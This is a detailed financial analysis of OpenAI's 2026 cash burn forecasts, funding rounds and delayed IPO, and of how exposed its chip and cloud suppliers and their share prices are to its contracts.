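The published totals for OpenAI's cash burn cover different years. In autumn 2025, OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion from 2025 through 2029. The "$111 billion more" reported in February 2026 is the increase in the forecast for 2026–2029, from $107 billion to $218 billion. Stan gives two later totals for 2026–2030, about $305 billion as of May and $278 billion as of July.

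To make the forecasts comparable, the table subtracts any positive cash flow at the end of the decade from the cash burned before then. The comparison assumes that the May and July totals already reflect this subtraction.

| Forecast made in | Net cash flow, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +$14bn |
| Autumn 2025 | −$69bn |
| February 2026 | −$179bn |
| May 2026 | about −$305bn |
| July 2026 | −$278bn |

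In early 2025, OpenAI expected to come out slightly ahead over the five years. Stan describes the July figure as an improvement. It is better than May's, but still $99 billion worse than February's.

OpenAI's forecast of how much cash it would burn in 2026 rose from $25 billion in February to $45 billion by December. It had previously not expected to burn that much until 2028, according to Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026*. Writing in DoNews and citing The Information, Yang (2026) attributes the outflow mainly to computing contracts and hardware, including OpenAI's own AI chip, Jalapeno, and a consumer device.

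Forecast burn for 2027 fell over the same period, from $57 billion to $40 billion, so the total for the two years hardly changed, rising from $82 billion to $85 billion. But OpenAI now plans to spend about $225 billion in cash over the two years (revenue plus burn), up from $174 billion in the February forecast. It expects higher revenue to cover nearly all of the increase, and $43 billion of the extra revenue has to come in 2027. If OpenAI spent as planned but earned only the $62 billion it forecast for 2027 in February, it would burn $83 billion that year.

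### Why compute spending rose faster than burn

Since February, OpenAI's compute plan has grown by $191 billion to $856 billion, even measured from the higher February figure of $665 billion, and its forecast burn has risen by $99 billion. Stan says the forecast burn fell while the compute plan grew from about $600 billion, but he measures the change in compute from February and the change in burn from May.

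Stan's explanation is that partners finance much of the construction. If OpenAI rents a $50 billion data centre for $12 billion a year from the start of 2029, it pays only $24 billion by the end of 2030. It could rent two such sites and still spend slightly less by then than it would on building one. But if both leases ran for five years, OpenAI would owe another $72 billion after 2030, when the forecast ends.

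OpenAI does rely on its partners in this way, but higher sales forecasts alone could explain the figures. If revenue grows steadily to the $350 billion forecast in July, it totals about $760 billion over the five years, $120 billion more than on the February path. Adding $278 billion of cash burn gives OpenAI $1.04 trillion to spend. It could pay the full $856 billion itself and have about $180 billion left for salaries, marketing and other costs.

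The explanation determines who bears the risk. A partner that finances a data centre loses money if OpenAI can't pay the rent. If OpenAI is relying on sales, a sales shortfall adds directly to the amount it has to raise. Revenue 10% below the July path would increase the five-year cash burn by $76 billion, nearly three times the improvement since May.

### The $122 billion round

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a funding round with "$122 billion in committed capital" at a valuation of $852 billion. That valuation includes the new money, so investors valued the existing company at $730 billion. OpenAI had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion a year earlier and $6.6 billion at $157 billion in October 2024, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026).

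Committed capital is money that investors have promised, and OpenAI did not receive all of it in March.

| Part of the round | Amount | When OpenAI gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first part | $15bn | At the start |
| Amazon, second part | $35bn | When it meets certain conditions |
| Nvidia | $30bn | No public schedule |
| SoftBank, Microsoft, funds and individuals | $42bn (by subtraction) | SoftBank pays in instalments |

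Amazon announced that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months" if OpenAI met certain conditions. GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works* reports that Amazon's filing blacked out those conditions and the events that would release Amazon from paying. Reaching one milestone could require Amazon to pay on five business days' notice. While the companies were still negotiating, PYMNTS's *Amazon’s $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI* cited a report that the money could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving artificial general intelligence, meaning human-level AI. If the final contract kept those terms, delaying the IPO may also have delayed the $35 billion.

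SoftBank's contribution depended on its ability to borrow. In the autumn it was reportedly selling about $11 billion of bonds to pay its next instalment.

Almost two thirds of the round came from Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing to OpenAI and so were partly financing their own sales. At about the same time, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its Amazon contract, an average of $12.5 billion a year. Amazon's $50 billion investment would cover the first four years at that rate. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any payment in computing credits, though, which Microsoft had used for part of its earlier investment.

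A rough count suggests that most of the $122 billion has arrived. In late 2025, HSBC's analysts counted $17.5 billion of cash and $24 billion of unused loans and promised investment. Adding the full March round and the $11 billion OpenAI received in November, then subtracting about $40 billion of burn, gives about $134 billion for the start of December 2026. Without Amazon's second payment, the total is $99 billion. A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion "on its balance sheet", which fits the higher total. But HSBC's starting figure is uncertain, and the person may have been counting more than cash. Yang gives only "over $100 billion" for the end of September.

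### The autumn round

Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* that, at the end of September, OpenAI was in early talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money. OpenAI wanted the round to fund it until its IPO. One person familiar with the talks said that investors were driving the demand, but none had signed a term sheet.

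Demand was weaker than OpenAI had hoped. The company lowered its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors wired $11 billion on 6 November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The other $9 billion was only a target.

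By early December OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients was interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that investors complained that OpenAI's finances were opaque and that it was burning cash too quickly. He adds that investors were also cautious because AI shares in general were falling, partly over fears of tighter regulation after the US midterm elections.

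Anthropic's IPO had also given investors an alternative. OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion was only 17% below Anthropic's IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion. One investor in both companies, quoted by Dina, said they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

The lower valuation was not obviously a better deal for investors, because the revenue figure had fallen by 29% and the price by only 11%. When OpenAI was asking for $1.4 trillion, investors believed its annualised revenue was near $70 billion, so the price was about 20 times sales. After the revenue figure was corrected to $50 billion, the new price of $1.25 trillion was 25 times sales.

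### The IPO and its delay

The IPO is the only source of money now in view that could cover several years of losses. Early talks were about raising at least $60 billion at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. OpenAI also has a bank credit line of about $4.7 billion, which it had not used by the end of March. Larger loans are expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

PYMNTS wrote in February that OpenAI was aiming to go public in the fourth quarter of 2026. In June the company announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, but said that going public might take "a while" because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that by late June the company was considering a delay until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation.

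Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in September and gave a different reason. In an interview quoted by Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, he spoke of the work that "safety and alignment" would require and of how industry and governments could cooperate, and called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Markets weren't the reason, according to the headline of Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it had failed internal safety tests. The next day, Altman said he wanted to make such decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company".

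Shareholders might well have punished OpenAI for cancelling the launch, which makes the safety explanation more credible. The explanation that OpenAI was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation is weaker by September, when it was already considering a private round at $1.2 trillion. Its finances may still have played a part. According to *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026), Friar had said that OpenAI needed to stabilise its financial runway before an IPO because of its large computing obligations. A prospectus would also have shown new investors the weak results from the first half of 2026, and waiting gave OpenAI time to report better quarters.

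EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. The third-quarter results would help the company, but it would probably also have to explain the November stall in any prospectus for a spring listing.

### How long the money would last

A company's runway is how long its cash will last if it raises no more. A simple calculation of OpenAI's runway starts with $130 billion in early December 2026 and assumes the company can spend all of it. OpenAI burns about $5 billion in December and $40 billion in 2027, as it now forecasts. For 2028 and 2029, the calculation uses OpenAI's February forecasts of $85 billion and $51 billion, because its later annual forecasts stop at 2027.

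On these assumptions, OpenAI would have $125 billion at the end of 2026, $85 billion a year later and nothing at the end of 2028. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Burn in 2027 | Cash at end of 2027 | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $40bn | $85bn | End of 2028 |
| OpenAI starts with $100bn | $40bn | $55bn | August 2028 |
| Revenue in 2027 is $62bn, not $105bn | $83bn | $42bn | Mid-2028 |
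| Revenue in 2027 is $50bn | $95bn | $30bn | May 2028 |

So OpenAI is not about to run out of money, even if sales stay at their November level throughout 2027. But it would have to act well before its cash ran out, because it needs a reserve and because lenders and suppliers would demand tougher terms as the cash dwindled. It could also cut its spending.

Raising the last $9 billion of the autumn round would make little difference, since it would cover less than six weeks of OpenAI's cash burn in 2028, and the credit line would cover about three. An IPO that raised $60 billion would be just large enough if OpenAI achieved the $39 billion of positive cash flow that it forecast in February for 2030, because the IPO would carry the company through 2029 with $9 billion to spare.

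July's forecast leaves a bigger gap. If OpenAI burns $45 billion of the $278 billion in 2026, it would burn the other $233 billion by the end of 2030. With $125 billion in the bank, it would need to raise another $108 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its record IPO.

A lower share price wouldn't necessarily prevent OpenAI from raising $108 billion, but it would leave existing shareholders with a smaller share of the company. New investors would get about 8% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, and about 15% at half that valuation.

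### What the investors' money says about the forecast

Investors in the private rounds have seen more of OpenAI's finances than the public has, and they have risked billions of dollars of their own or their clients' money. Their investment is decent evidence that they think large future profits are possible, but it doesn't show that they expect $280 billion of revenue in 2030.

An investor could reasonably buy OpenAI shares while believing that the company will probably miss its forecast. Suppose the investor thinks there is a 40% chance that OpenAI will reach its forecast and be worth $4 trillion in four years, and a 60% chance that it will fall short and be worth $400 billion. Its expected value in four years would be $1.84 trillion. If OpenAI issued no new shares in the meantime, buying at a valuation of $1.25 trillion would bring an expected return of about 10% a year.

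Investors can also profit long before 2030. Those who bought shares in March at an $852 billion valuation had a paper gain of about 47% by November, when others bought at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Amazon and Nvidia had another reason to invest, because OpenAI buys their products.

The $1.25 trillion valuation is also based on the sale of less than 1% of the company in November, whereas the March investors bought about 14%. A few enthusiastic buyers can set the price of a stake as small as November's, and OpenAI might have had to accept a much lower valuation to raise another $122 billion.

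The difficulty of raising the last $9 billion is also limited evidence against the forecast. An investor who turns down OpenAI at $1.25 trillion may just want a lower price, or prefer Anthropic's shares, which are easy to sell. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public below $1.25 trillion unless the mood around AI improved quickly.

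## Suppliers' filings: how far chip and cloud companies depend on OpenAI

At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's contracted future sales, and its share of Oracle's is probably similar. Both suppliers must report their contracts, spending and debts every quarter, and their filings are the best public evidence of how much computing OpenAI has promised to buy. They provide much less evidence of whether OpenAI can pay, because suppliers rarely name their customers or publish the full terms of a contract.

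### How a contract becomes backlog

Backlog is the value of contracted sales that a supplier hasn't delivered yet. Suppose a cloud company signs a five-year, $50 billion contract for a data centre that will open in 18 months. Its backlog rises by $50 billion that day, while its revenue and cash stay the same. For the next 18 months it spends money on chips and buildings. Once the data centre opens, the company books $10 billion of revenue a year and its backlog falls by the same amount. If the customer pays in advance, the cash arrives before the revenue, and the supplier records the payment as a liability until it provides the service.

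Oracle's backlog grew much faster than its revenue after it signed with OpenAI. The backlog was about $138 billion at the end of May 2025. Three months later, Oracle reported a backlog of $455 billion, up 359% from a year earlier, while revenue had grown only 12%. Revenue growth took another year to reach 30%.

A supplier can't count the full face value of its contracts as future revenue. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) subtracts its estimates of credits for service failures, revenue it may lose through late delivery, and capacity it has a right to resell. That left $98.8 billion at the end of March. CoreWeave expected to book 36% of that within two years, 39% in the following two years, and the remaining 25% in years five through seven.

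A supplier doesn't reduce its backlog to reflect the chance that a large customer will run out of money in 2029. A delay may not change the backlog either. When a data centre for one of CoreWeave's customers ran late in 2025, the two companies moved the dates and kept the contract's total value, according to Fortune (2025). The backlog didn't shrink, although CoreWeave would have to wait longer for the money.

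### OpenAI's share of each backlog

Of the suppliers in the table, only Microsoft has disclosed what share of its backlog comes from OpenAI. The other percentages are the published size of OpenAI's contracts divided by the supplier's backlog. They are upper limits, because OpenAI has already used some of what it ordered.

| Supplier | Date | Backlog | From OpenAI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | August 2026 | $664bn | about $300bn | up to 45% |
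| Microsoft | December 2025 | $625bn | about $281bn | 45% (disclosed) |
| Microsoft | June 2026 | $678bn | – | about 40% (estimate) |
| Amazon's cloud business | December 2025 | $244bn | $38bn | up to 16% |
| CoreWeave | December 2025 | $66.8bn | up to $22.4bn | up to 34% |
| CoreWeave | September 2026 | $132.5bn | up to $22.4bn | up to 17% |

Microsoft's backlog from business customers rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. OpenAI signed a $250 billion contract with Microsoft that October. On its January earnings call, Microsoft said OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the backlog. Three months earlier, when analysts asked how much the backlog depended on a few customers, chief financial officer Amy Hood said it covered "numerous products" and "customers of all sizes", according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.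 She was describing the $392 billion backlog, which did not yet include the new contract.

OpenAI accounts for a much smaller share of Microsoft's current sales than of its backlog. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion between July and September 2026, or 11% of Microsoft's revenue of $92.3 billion. The German site produces its articles with the help of AI, so the figure needs checking, but it is plausible because it equals a little under half of OpenAI's adjusted costs for the quarter, and Microsoft received about half of OpenAI's spending in 2025. The $10 billion also equals what OpenAI earned from its customers that quarter.

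Amazon's figure is out of date, because OpenAI added $100 billion to its contract in February 2026. That alone would have raised OpenAI's share of the backlog to about 40%. Anthropic's $110 billion of commitments to Amazon, if all of them were new, would lower it to about 30%, but the two AI companies would then make up more than half of the backlog. Amazon would be less exposed to trouble at OpenAI but more exposed to a fall in demand for AI as a whole.

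CoreWeave has diversified faster. AllMind's *5 Reasons Investors Should Not Bet Against CoreWeave Stock* lists a $35.2 billion commitment from Meta, much larger than OpenAI's. CoreWeave's backlog doubled in nine months while OpenAI's contracts stayed the same size, so OpenAI's share of it halved.

OpenAI's indirect share may be larger. CoreWeave identifies its biggest customers only by letter, and "Customer A" provided 45% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, down from 72% a year earlier. Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer when it went public in 2025, and some of the capacity Microsoft rents from others may serve OpenAI. If so, Microsoft and the company it rents from would each have a contract for the same machines in their backlog, and adding the two backlogs would count OpenAI's demand twice.

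AMD and Broadcom haven't disclosed OpenAI's share of their orders. In December 2025, Broadcom told analysts that it had $73 billion of AI orders for the next 18 months, including $21 billion from Anthropic. It said it expected little from OpenAI in 2026. Cerebras, a much smaller chipmaker, probably depends on OpenAI more than any company in the table does, since its OpenAI contract is worth over $10 billion.

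### Oracle's contract, from signing to repayment

Of OpenAI's suppliers, Oracle depends most on a single OpenAI contract. OpenAI's payments of about $60 billion a year would be twice the current annual sales of Oracle's cloud infrastructure business, and two thirds of the $90 billion in total revenue that Oracle (2026) expects for the year to May 2027.

OpenAI's payments were due to start in 2027, but Oracle has to spend money before then. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 4.5 gigawatts of data centres cost about $225 billion. If chips and other equipment make up 80% of that, Oracle needs around $180 billion of equipment. Developers build most of the data centres and rent them to Oracle, so Oracle needs the developers to borrow too. In November 2025, The Irish Times reported that banks were discussing a $38 billion loan for some of these sites.

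Oracle can't pay for all this from its existing business. It reported that its operations brought in $32.0 billion of cash in the year to May 2026 and that it spent $23.7 billion more than that, so its capital spending was about $56 billion. At that rate, buying the equipment for OpenAI alone would take more than three years.

Oracle has borrowed, sold shares and asked customers to pay early. It already had more than $100 billion of debt in November 2025. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half of it by borrowing. Between June and August it sold $20 billion of new shares. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* puts capital spending in those three months at $28.45 billion, or $17.97 billion after subtracting customers' prepayments. Oracle spent $5 billion more than its operations brought in that quarter.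 Without the $10.5 billion of prepayments, the gap would have been about $16 billion.

Oracle hasn't named the customers that paid early. If OpenAI was one of them, the early payment would help explain why OpenAI's cash burn rose so sharply in the second half of 2026.

Oracle will take years to turn its $664 billion backlog into revenue. Mark (2026), in *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*, writes that Oracle expects to recognize only 13% of it, about $86 billion, as revenue within twelve months. That leaves $578 billion for later.

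An invented example for one gigawatt shows what happens to the debt if OpenAI doesn't pay as planned. Oracle borrows $40 billion at 6% interest to buy the equipment. OpenAI is due to pay $13 billion a year for five years, close to the rate in the real contract. Rent, electricity and staff cost Oracle $3 billion a year, leaving $10 billion for interest and repayment.

| What OpenAI does | Debt left after five years of service |
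|---|---|
| Pays in full and on time | None, with about $3bn to spare |
| Starts paying a year late | $4bn |
| Buys a quarter less, and Oracle resells that part at half price | $6bn |
| Buys a quarter less, and nobody else wants it | $15bn |

In the second case, Oracle pays interest and running costs for a year without receiving anything, and the chips are six years old when the five years of service end. In the last case, the same loss on all 4.5 gigawatts would leave Oracle with about $70 billion of debt and equipment that few customers would pay much for. If OpenAI stopped paying after two years, Oracle would still owe $24 billion per gigawatt, but it would have fairly new chips to rent to someone else.

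The debt is Oracle's in every case, and its lenders can't make OpenAI pay. Oracle must also pay its rent whether or not OpenAI has paid. In its report for November 2025, Oracle disclosed $248 billion of future lease payments, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, on leases of 15 to 19 years. OpenAI's contract lasts about five years, so even if OpenAI pays every bill, Oracle will need it to renew, or will need another customer, for the remaining ten years or more of a typical lease.

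Oracle has some protection because it buys equipment as each site nears completion. If OpenAI got into difficulty in 2027, Oracle could cancel or redirect the later orders. According to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, customers pay in advance or supply their own hardware under the vast majority of the contracts Oracle added in the summer of 2026. Oracle says these contracts won't require it to raise more capital. However, they are only the newest part of its backlog, and Oracle hasn't said whether OpenAI's much larger contract from 2025 now has similar terms.

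### CoreWeave's borrowing

CoreWeave depends less on OpenAI than Oracle does, but it is less able to absorb a problem with any customer. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, reports that CoreWeave incurred $846 million of interest in the third quarter of 2026, or 23% of its $3.66 billion revenue. It spent $7.5 billion more cash than it took in that quarter, and its operating cash flow was positive only because customers paid $2.1 billion in advance.

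CoreWeave has little profit to absorb a late payment. In the second quarter, it had an adjusted operating profit of $128 million, or 5% of revenue, before interest and tax, and an adjusted loss of $567 million after them (CoreWeave, 2026).

CoreWeave raised its sales forecast and ruled out new unsecured debt for now, but one analyst called it "a structurally challenged business" (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Without unsecured loans, which give the lender no claim on particular property, CoreWeave must rely more on customers' prepayments and on loans backed by chips and contracts. A lender who accepts a contract with OpenAI as security has to judge whether OpenAI will pay, so doubts about OpenAI could make it harder for CoreWeave to build even if OpenAI has not missed a payment.

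CoreWeave expects another $9 billion in prepayments, which reduce the amount it has to borrow. But if OpenAI pays a supplier early, it has to raise that cash from its own investors sooner.

### When suppliers invest in their customer

Four of OpenAI's suppliers also have a financial stake in its success.

| Supplier | Financial tie | What OpenAI buys |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30bn share purchase; up to $105bn of support for the Ohio campus | Chips and computing capacity |
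| Amazon | $15bn of shares, and $35bn more under certain conditions | $138bn of cloud services |
| Microsoft | 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, before later share sales | $250bn of cloud services |
| AMD | Rights for OpenAI to buy up to 160 million AMD shares | 6 GW of chips |

Nvidia's original plan tied its investment most closely to its sales. It would have invested up to $100 billion for 10 gigawatts, about a fifth of the cost of each gigawatt, in effect giving OpenAI a large discount in exchange for shares. The $30 billion share purchase that replaced it has no published link to the number of gigawatts. But if Nvidia's support for the Ohio campus reaches $105 billion, it will have backed OpenAI with up to $135 billion, more than it first planned.

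In AMD's deal, by contrast, the customer gets a stake in the supplier. Under the terms announced in October 2025, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, for one cent each. It earns the right in stages as it installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises, with the last stage at $600 a share. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI could sell them to buy chips. AMD pays no cash, but its other shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company. Under accounting rules, shares given to a customer count as a discount, so AMD has to subtract their value from its reported sales. But it uses their value on the day it granted the rights, which could be far below what OpenAI eventually gets.

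Microsoft counts OpenAI's payments as cloud revenue but reports its share of OpenAI's losses lower in its accounts, among the results of its investments. Those losses reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Parameter. The growth of Microsoft's cloud business therefore reflects OpenAI's payments but not the losses those payments help cause.

Critics call these arrangements circular financing. To see why, suppose Nvidia pays OpenAI $1 for new shares. OpenAI uses the dollar to rent computing from a cloud company, which spends 60 cents of it on Nvidia chips that cost Nvidia 15 cents to make.

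The cloud company reports $1 of revenue and Nvidia reports 60 cents, although nobody outside the three companies has bought anything. Nvidia also reports a profit of 45 cents on the chips, because the $1 it spent on OpenAI shares counts as an investment rather than a cost. In cash, it has paid out $1.15, including 15 cents to make the chips, and received 60 cents. If the shares are still worth $1, Nvidia is 45 cents better off. If they become worthless, it has lost 55 cents, and its own money paid for the chips it reported selling.

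Lending to customers is an old and mostly harmless practice. Carmakers lend people money to buy cars, and the sales are sound because the buyers repay the loans from wages they earn elsewhere. In the late 1990s, telephone equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to new network companies that had few customers of their own. When those companies failed, the equipment makers lost both the money they had lent and the future orders.

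OpenAI falls between these cases. It expects about $35 billion of revenue and $80 billion of cash spending in 2026, so customers would cover about 44% of its spending. The first $45 billion from Amazon and Nvidia would cover the rest if Nvidia paid in full during the year. OpenAI therefore couldn't buy this much computing in 2026 without investors, and its suppliers are among the largest. It expects customers to cover 72% of its spending in 2027, but they would cover only 34% if revenue were $50 billion and spending went ahead as planned.

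The suppliers' money makes demand look stronger than OpenAI's sales alone could support, but it doesn't make the demand fictitious. Nearly 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, and neither they nor OpenAI's business customers are part of this circular financing. Investors such as SoftBank also provided tens of billions of dollars, though they too expect to profit from OpenAI's growth.

The effect on each supplier depends on how its investment compares with its sales. Nvidia's $30 billion investment is about 14% of its revenue for the year to January 2026, so even if all of it came back as chip orders, most of Nvidia's sales would still come from elsewhere. Amazon's $50 billion investment is 36% of the value of OpenAI's contract with it. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI over several years and received more than that from it in 2025 alone. Microsoft's own investment can't account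 for those payments, but OpenAI can also pay Microsoft with cash from Amazon or Nvidia.

If OpenAI's sales disappoint, its orders for computing and the value of its shares are both likely to fall. A supplier that owns OpenAI shares would then lose revenue and part of its investment at the same time, when it may also have spare machines to sell.

### The suppliers' reply

Suppliers answer that they have more customers than machines, so a circular deal can't be creating the demand. The best support for this is in Oracle's latest results. According to AlphaSense, Oracle was using 97.9% of its AI chips in the summer of 2026. When contracts for such chips ended, it renewed them or resold the capacity at prices 20% higher, although old equipment normally gets cheaper. CoreWeave's CEO, Michael Intrator, said in August that near-term capacity "remains effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave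 CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*).

In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia denied that its growth relied on loans to customers. That denial is less persuasive now, because Nvidia has since bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares and agreed to support the Ohio campus.

The high prices are good evidence that Oracle could find new customers for a modest amount of capacity today. But OpenAI's contract is for 4.5 gigawatts, more than five times what Oracle delivered to all its AI customers that summer. Anthropic would be an obvious replacement, since it has been short of computing and spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter. Even if it moved all that spending to Oracle, at that rate it would pay about $20 billion a year, a third of what OpenAI is supposed to pay.

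OpenAI's own demand is part of the reason for today's shortage. If OpenAI cut its orders, the capacity it no longer used at Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Oracle would come onto the market at the same time. Prices could fall quickly, and other AI companies might be cutting their orders for the same reasons.

### Which suppliers could lose most

A supplier is safest if it can sell the same machines to somebody else and doesn't need the rent to pay its lenders.

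| Supplier | Could others use what OpenAI gives up? | Ability to absorb a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon | Mostly, through their many other cloud customers | High; pay for construction from operating cash |
| Nvidia | Yes, for standard chips | High, but it also owns shares and supports the Ohio site |
| AMD | Yes, for standard chips | OpenAI earns shares only as it buys |
| Broadcom | Not the chips that OpenAI designs | Has other large AI customers |
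| CoreWeave | Yes, while the shortage lasts | Low; interest takes 23% of revenue |
| Oracle | Only partly, because the sites are so large | Medium; profitable, but with heavy debt and long leases |

Microsoft planned for this problem early. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts in October 2025 that Microsoft was building "fungible" capacity, which it can move between customers and kinds of work. CRN reports that he said the company had turned some business away and that each time, "the day after, I feel better". In the same month, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing orders, which left more of the largest sites to suppliers with weaker finances. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would still have a lot of spare capacity, but it could use much of it for its own products.

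Custom chips are harder for other companies to reuse. Broadcom is making processors to OpenAI's design, and no other company has software written for them. Broadcom's risk is small so far because few orders are firm.

Nvidia partly protects CoreWeave against falling demand. In 2025, it agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion. That is less than 5% of CoreWeave's backlog, so if its largest customers all cut back, the order would cover only a small part of the loss. Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips at the same time.

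Oracle is the company most exposed to OpenAI in particular, because OpenAI accounts for a large share of its backlog, it relies on borrowed money, and its sites need a very large tenant. Oracle could probably survive a late payment, since its older software business is profitable. A permanent 25% cut in OpenAI's spending would be much more serious if Oracle couldn't fill the space.

OpenAI depends on its suppliers' finances too. If lenders refused to lend Oracle more money, Oracle couldn't buy the equipment for the remaining sites, even if OpenAI's sales were on target. OpenAI would spend less than planned, but it would fall up to 4.5 gigawatts short of the 30 it wants by 2030. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of sales to capacity, 4.5 gigawatts would support about $47 billion of annual revenue.

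## Market reactions: shares, bonds and official warnings

Late on Thursday, 3 December 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. On Friday, shares in the companies that supply or finance OpenAI fell in Seoul, Tokyo and New York.

| Company | Role | Change at the close, 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents out computing | −12% |
| AMD | Chips | −8.02% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −7.82% |
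| Nvidia | Chips | −7.81% |
| Oracle | Rents out computing | −7.8% |
| SoftBank | OpenAI shareholder | −7% |
| SK hynix | Memory chips | −6.28% |
| Samsung | Memory chips | −6.07% |

None of these figures is premarket, though Oracle's, from BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, may date from shortly before the close. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) gives the falls for the three American chipmakers. The time of measurement makes some difference, since Nvidia was down nearly 9% at one point in the morning and 8.1% an hour before the close.

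### What else moved prices that day

To estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price, analysts compare the price just before and just after the news, then subtract the movement of the whole market. CoreWeave fell 12% while the Nasdaq index fell 2.37%, so about ten percentage points of its fall came from something specific to CoreWeave or its industry. The comparison works only if nothing else important happened in the same hours, but many other important things happened on 4 December.

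Nvidia had the most other bad news. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had testified to the Senate on Thursday about Nvidia chips that ended up in China. On Friday the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report. According to Deutscher's *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (2026), regulators were already looking into possible accounting problems at the company. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) attributes Nvidia's fall to the late filing.

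There was also a weak American jobs report, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) quotes Russ Mould of the investment firm AJ Bell, who thought that warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare to upgrade encryption quickly had already unsettled markets.

Trading in Seoul is better evidence than trading in New York, because the Korean exchange closed hours before the jobs report and very probably before Semafor's story. The Seoul trading also makes the Senate hearing an unlikely cause. *KOSPI pares 3% intraday gain as Nvidia CEO's testimony weighs* (Park, 2026) reports that nervousness about Huang's testimony held Korean shares back on Wednesday. But American technology shares rose after the hearing, and Yonhap's *Seoul shares start sharply higher on chip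 gains* (2026) describes Korean investors following them on Friday morning.

Yonhap's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026) reports that the main Korean index, the KOSPI, rose almost 3% before turning negative at 11:43 a.m., which was Thursday evening in New York, and closing down 5%. It fell 7.8% from its high in a few hours. SoftBank swung even more in Tokyo, from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7%, a fall of about 19% in one session. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributes that swing partly to the report on OpenAI.

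Even in Seoul, OpenAI was not the only cause of the fall. Seo Sang-young of Mirae Asset Securities told Yonhap that investors were also taking profits after six days of gains, and the index ended the day only slightly below its level on 1 December. Hyundai Motor and the defence company Hanwha Aerospace each lost almost 4%, though neither makes its money from AI chips. The won moved by only about 0.1% against the dollar that day, so the exchange rate probably explains little of the fall.

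The report on OpenAI very likely started the fall in Asia and contributed to the one in New York. Nobody can separate its effect on Nvidia's shares from that of the company's late filing. But AMD and Broadcom fell as much as Nvidia without a late filing of their own, which suggests that worries about AI spending played a large part.

Investors also seem to have marked down the whole industry, not just OpenAI's suppliers. Two of CoreWeave's competitors, Nebius and Iren, each closed 11% lower. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI can therefore explain only a small part of its 12% fall, unless Nebius and Iren depend on OpenAI about as much as CoreWeave does.

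Anthropic's shares rose 4%, which could mean that investors expected it to win business from OpenAI. If they had concluded that customers were losing interest in AI, Anthropic's shares should have fallen too. Another possible explanation is Inquisitr's report the evening before that Anthropic was about to join the Nasdaq-100 and that funds tracking the index would have to buy roughly $6 billion of its shares.

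### Earlier reports about OpenAI

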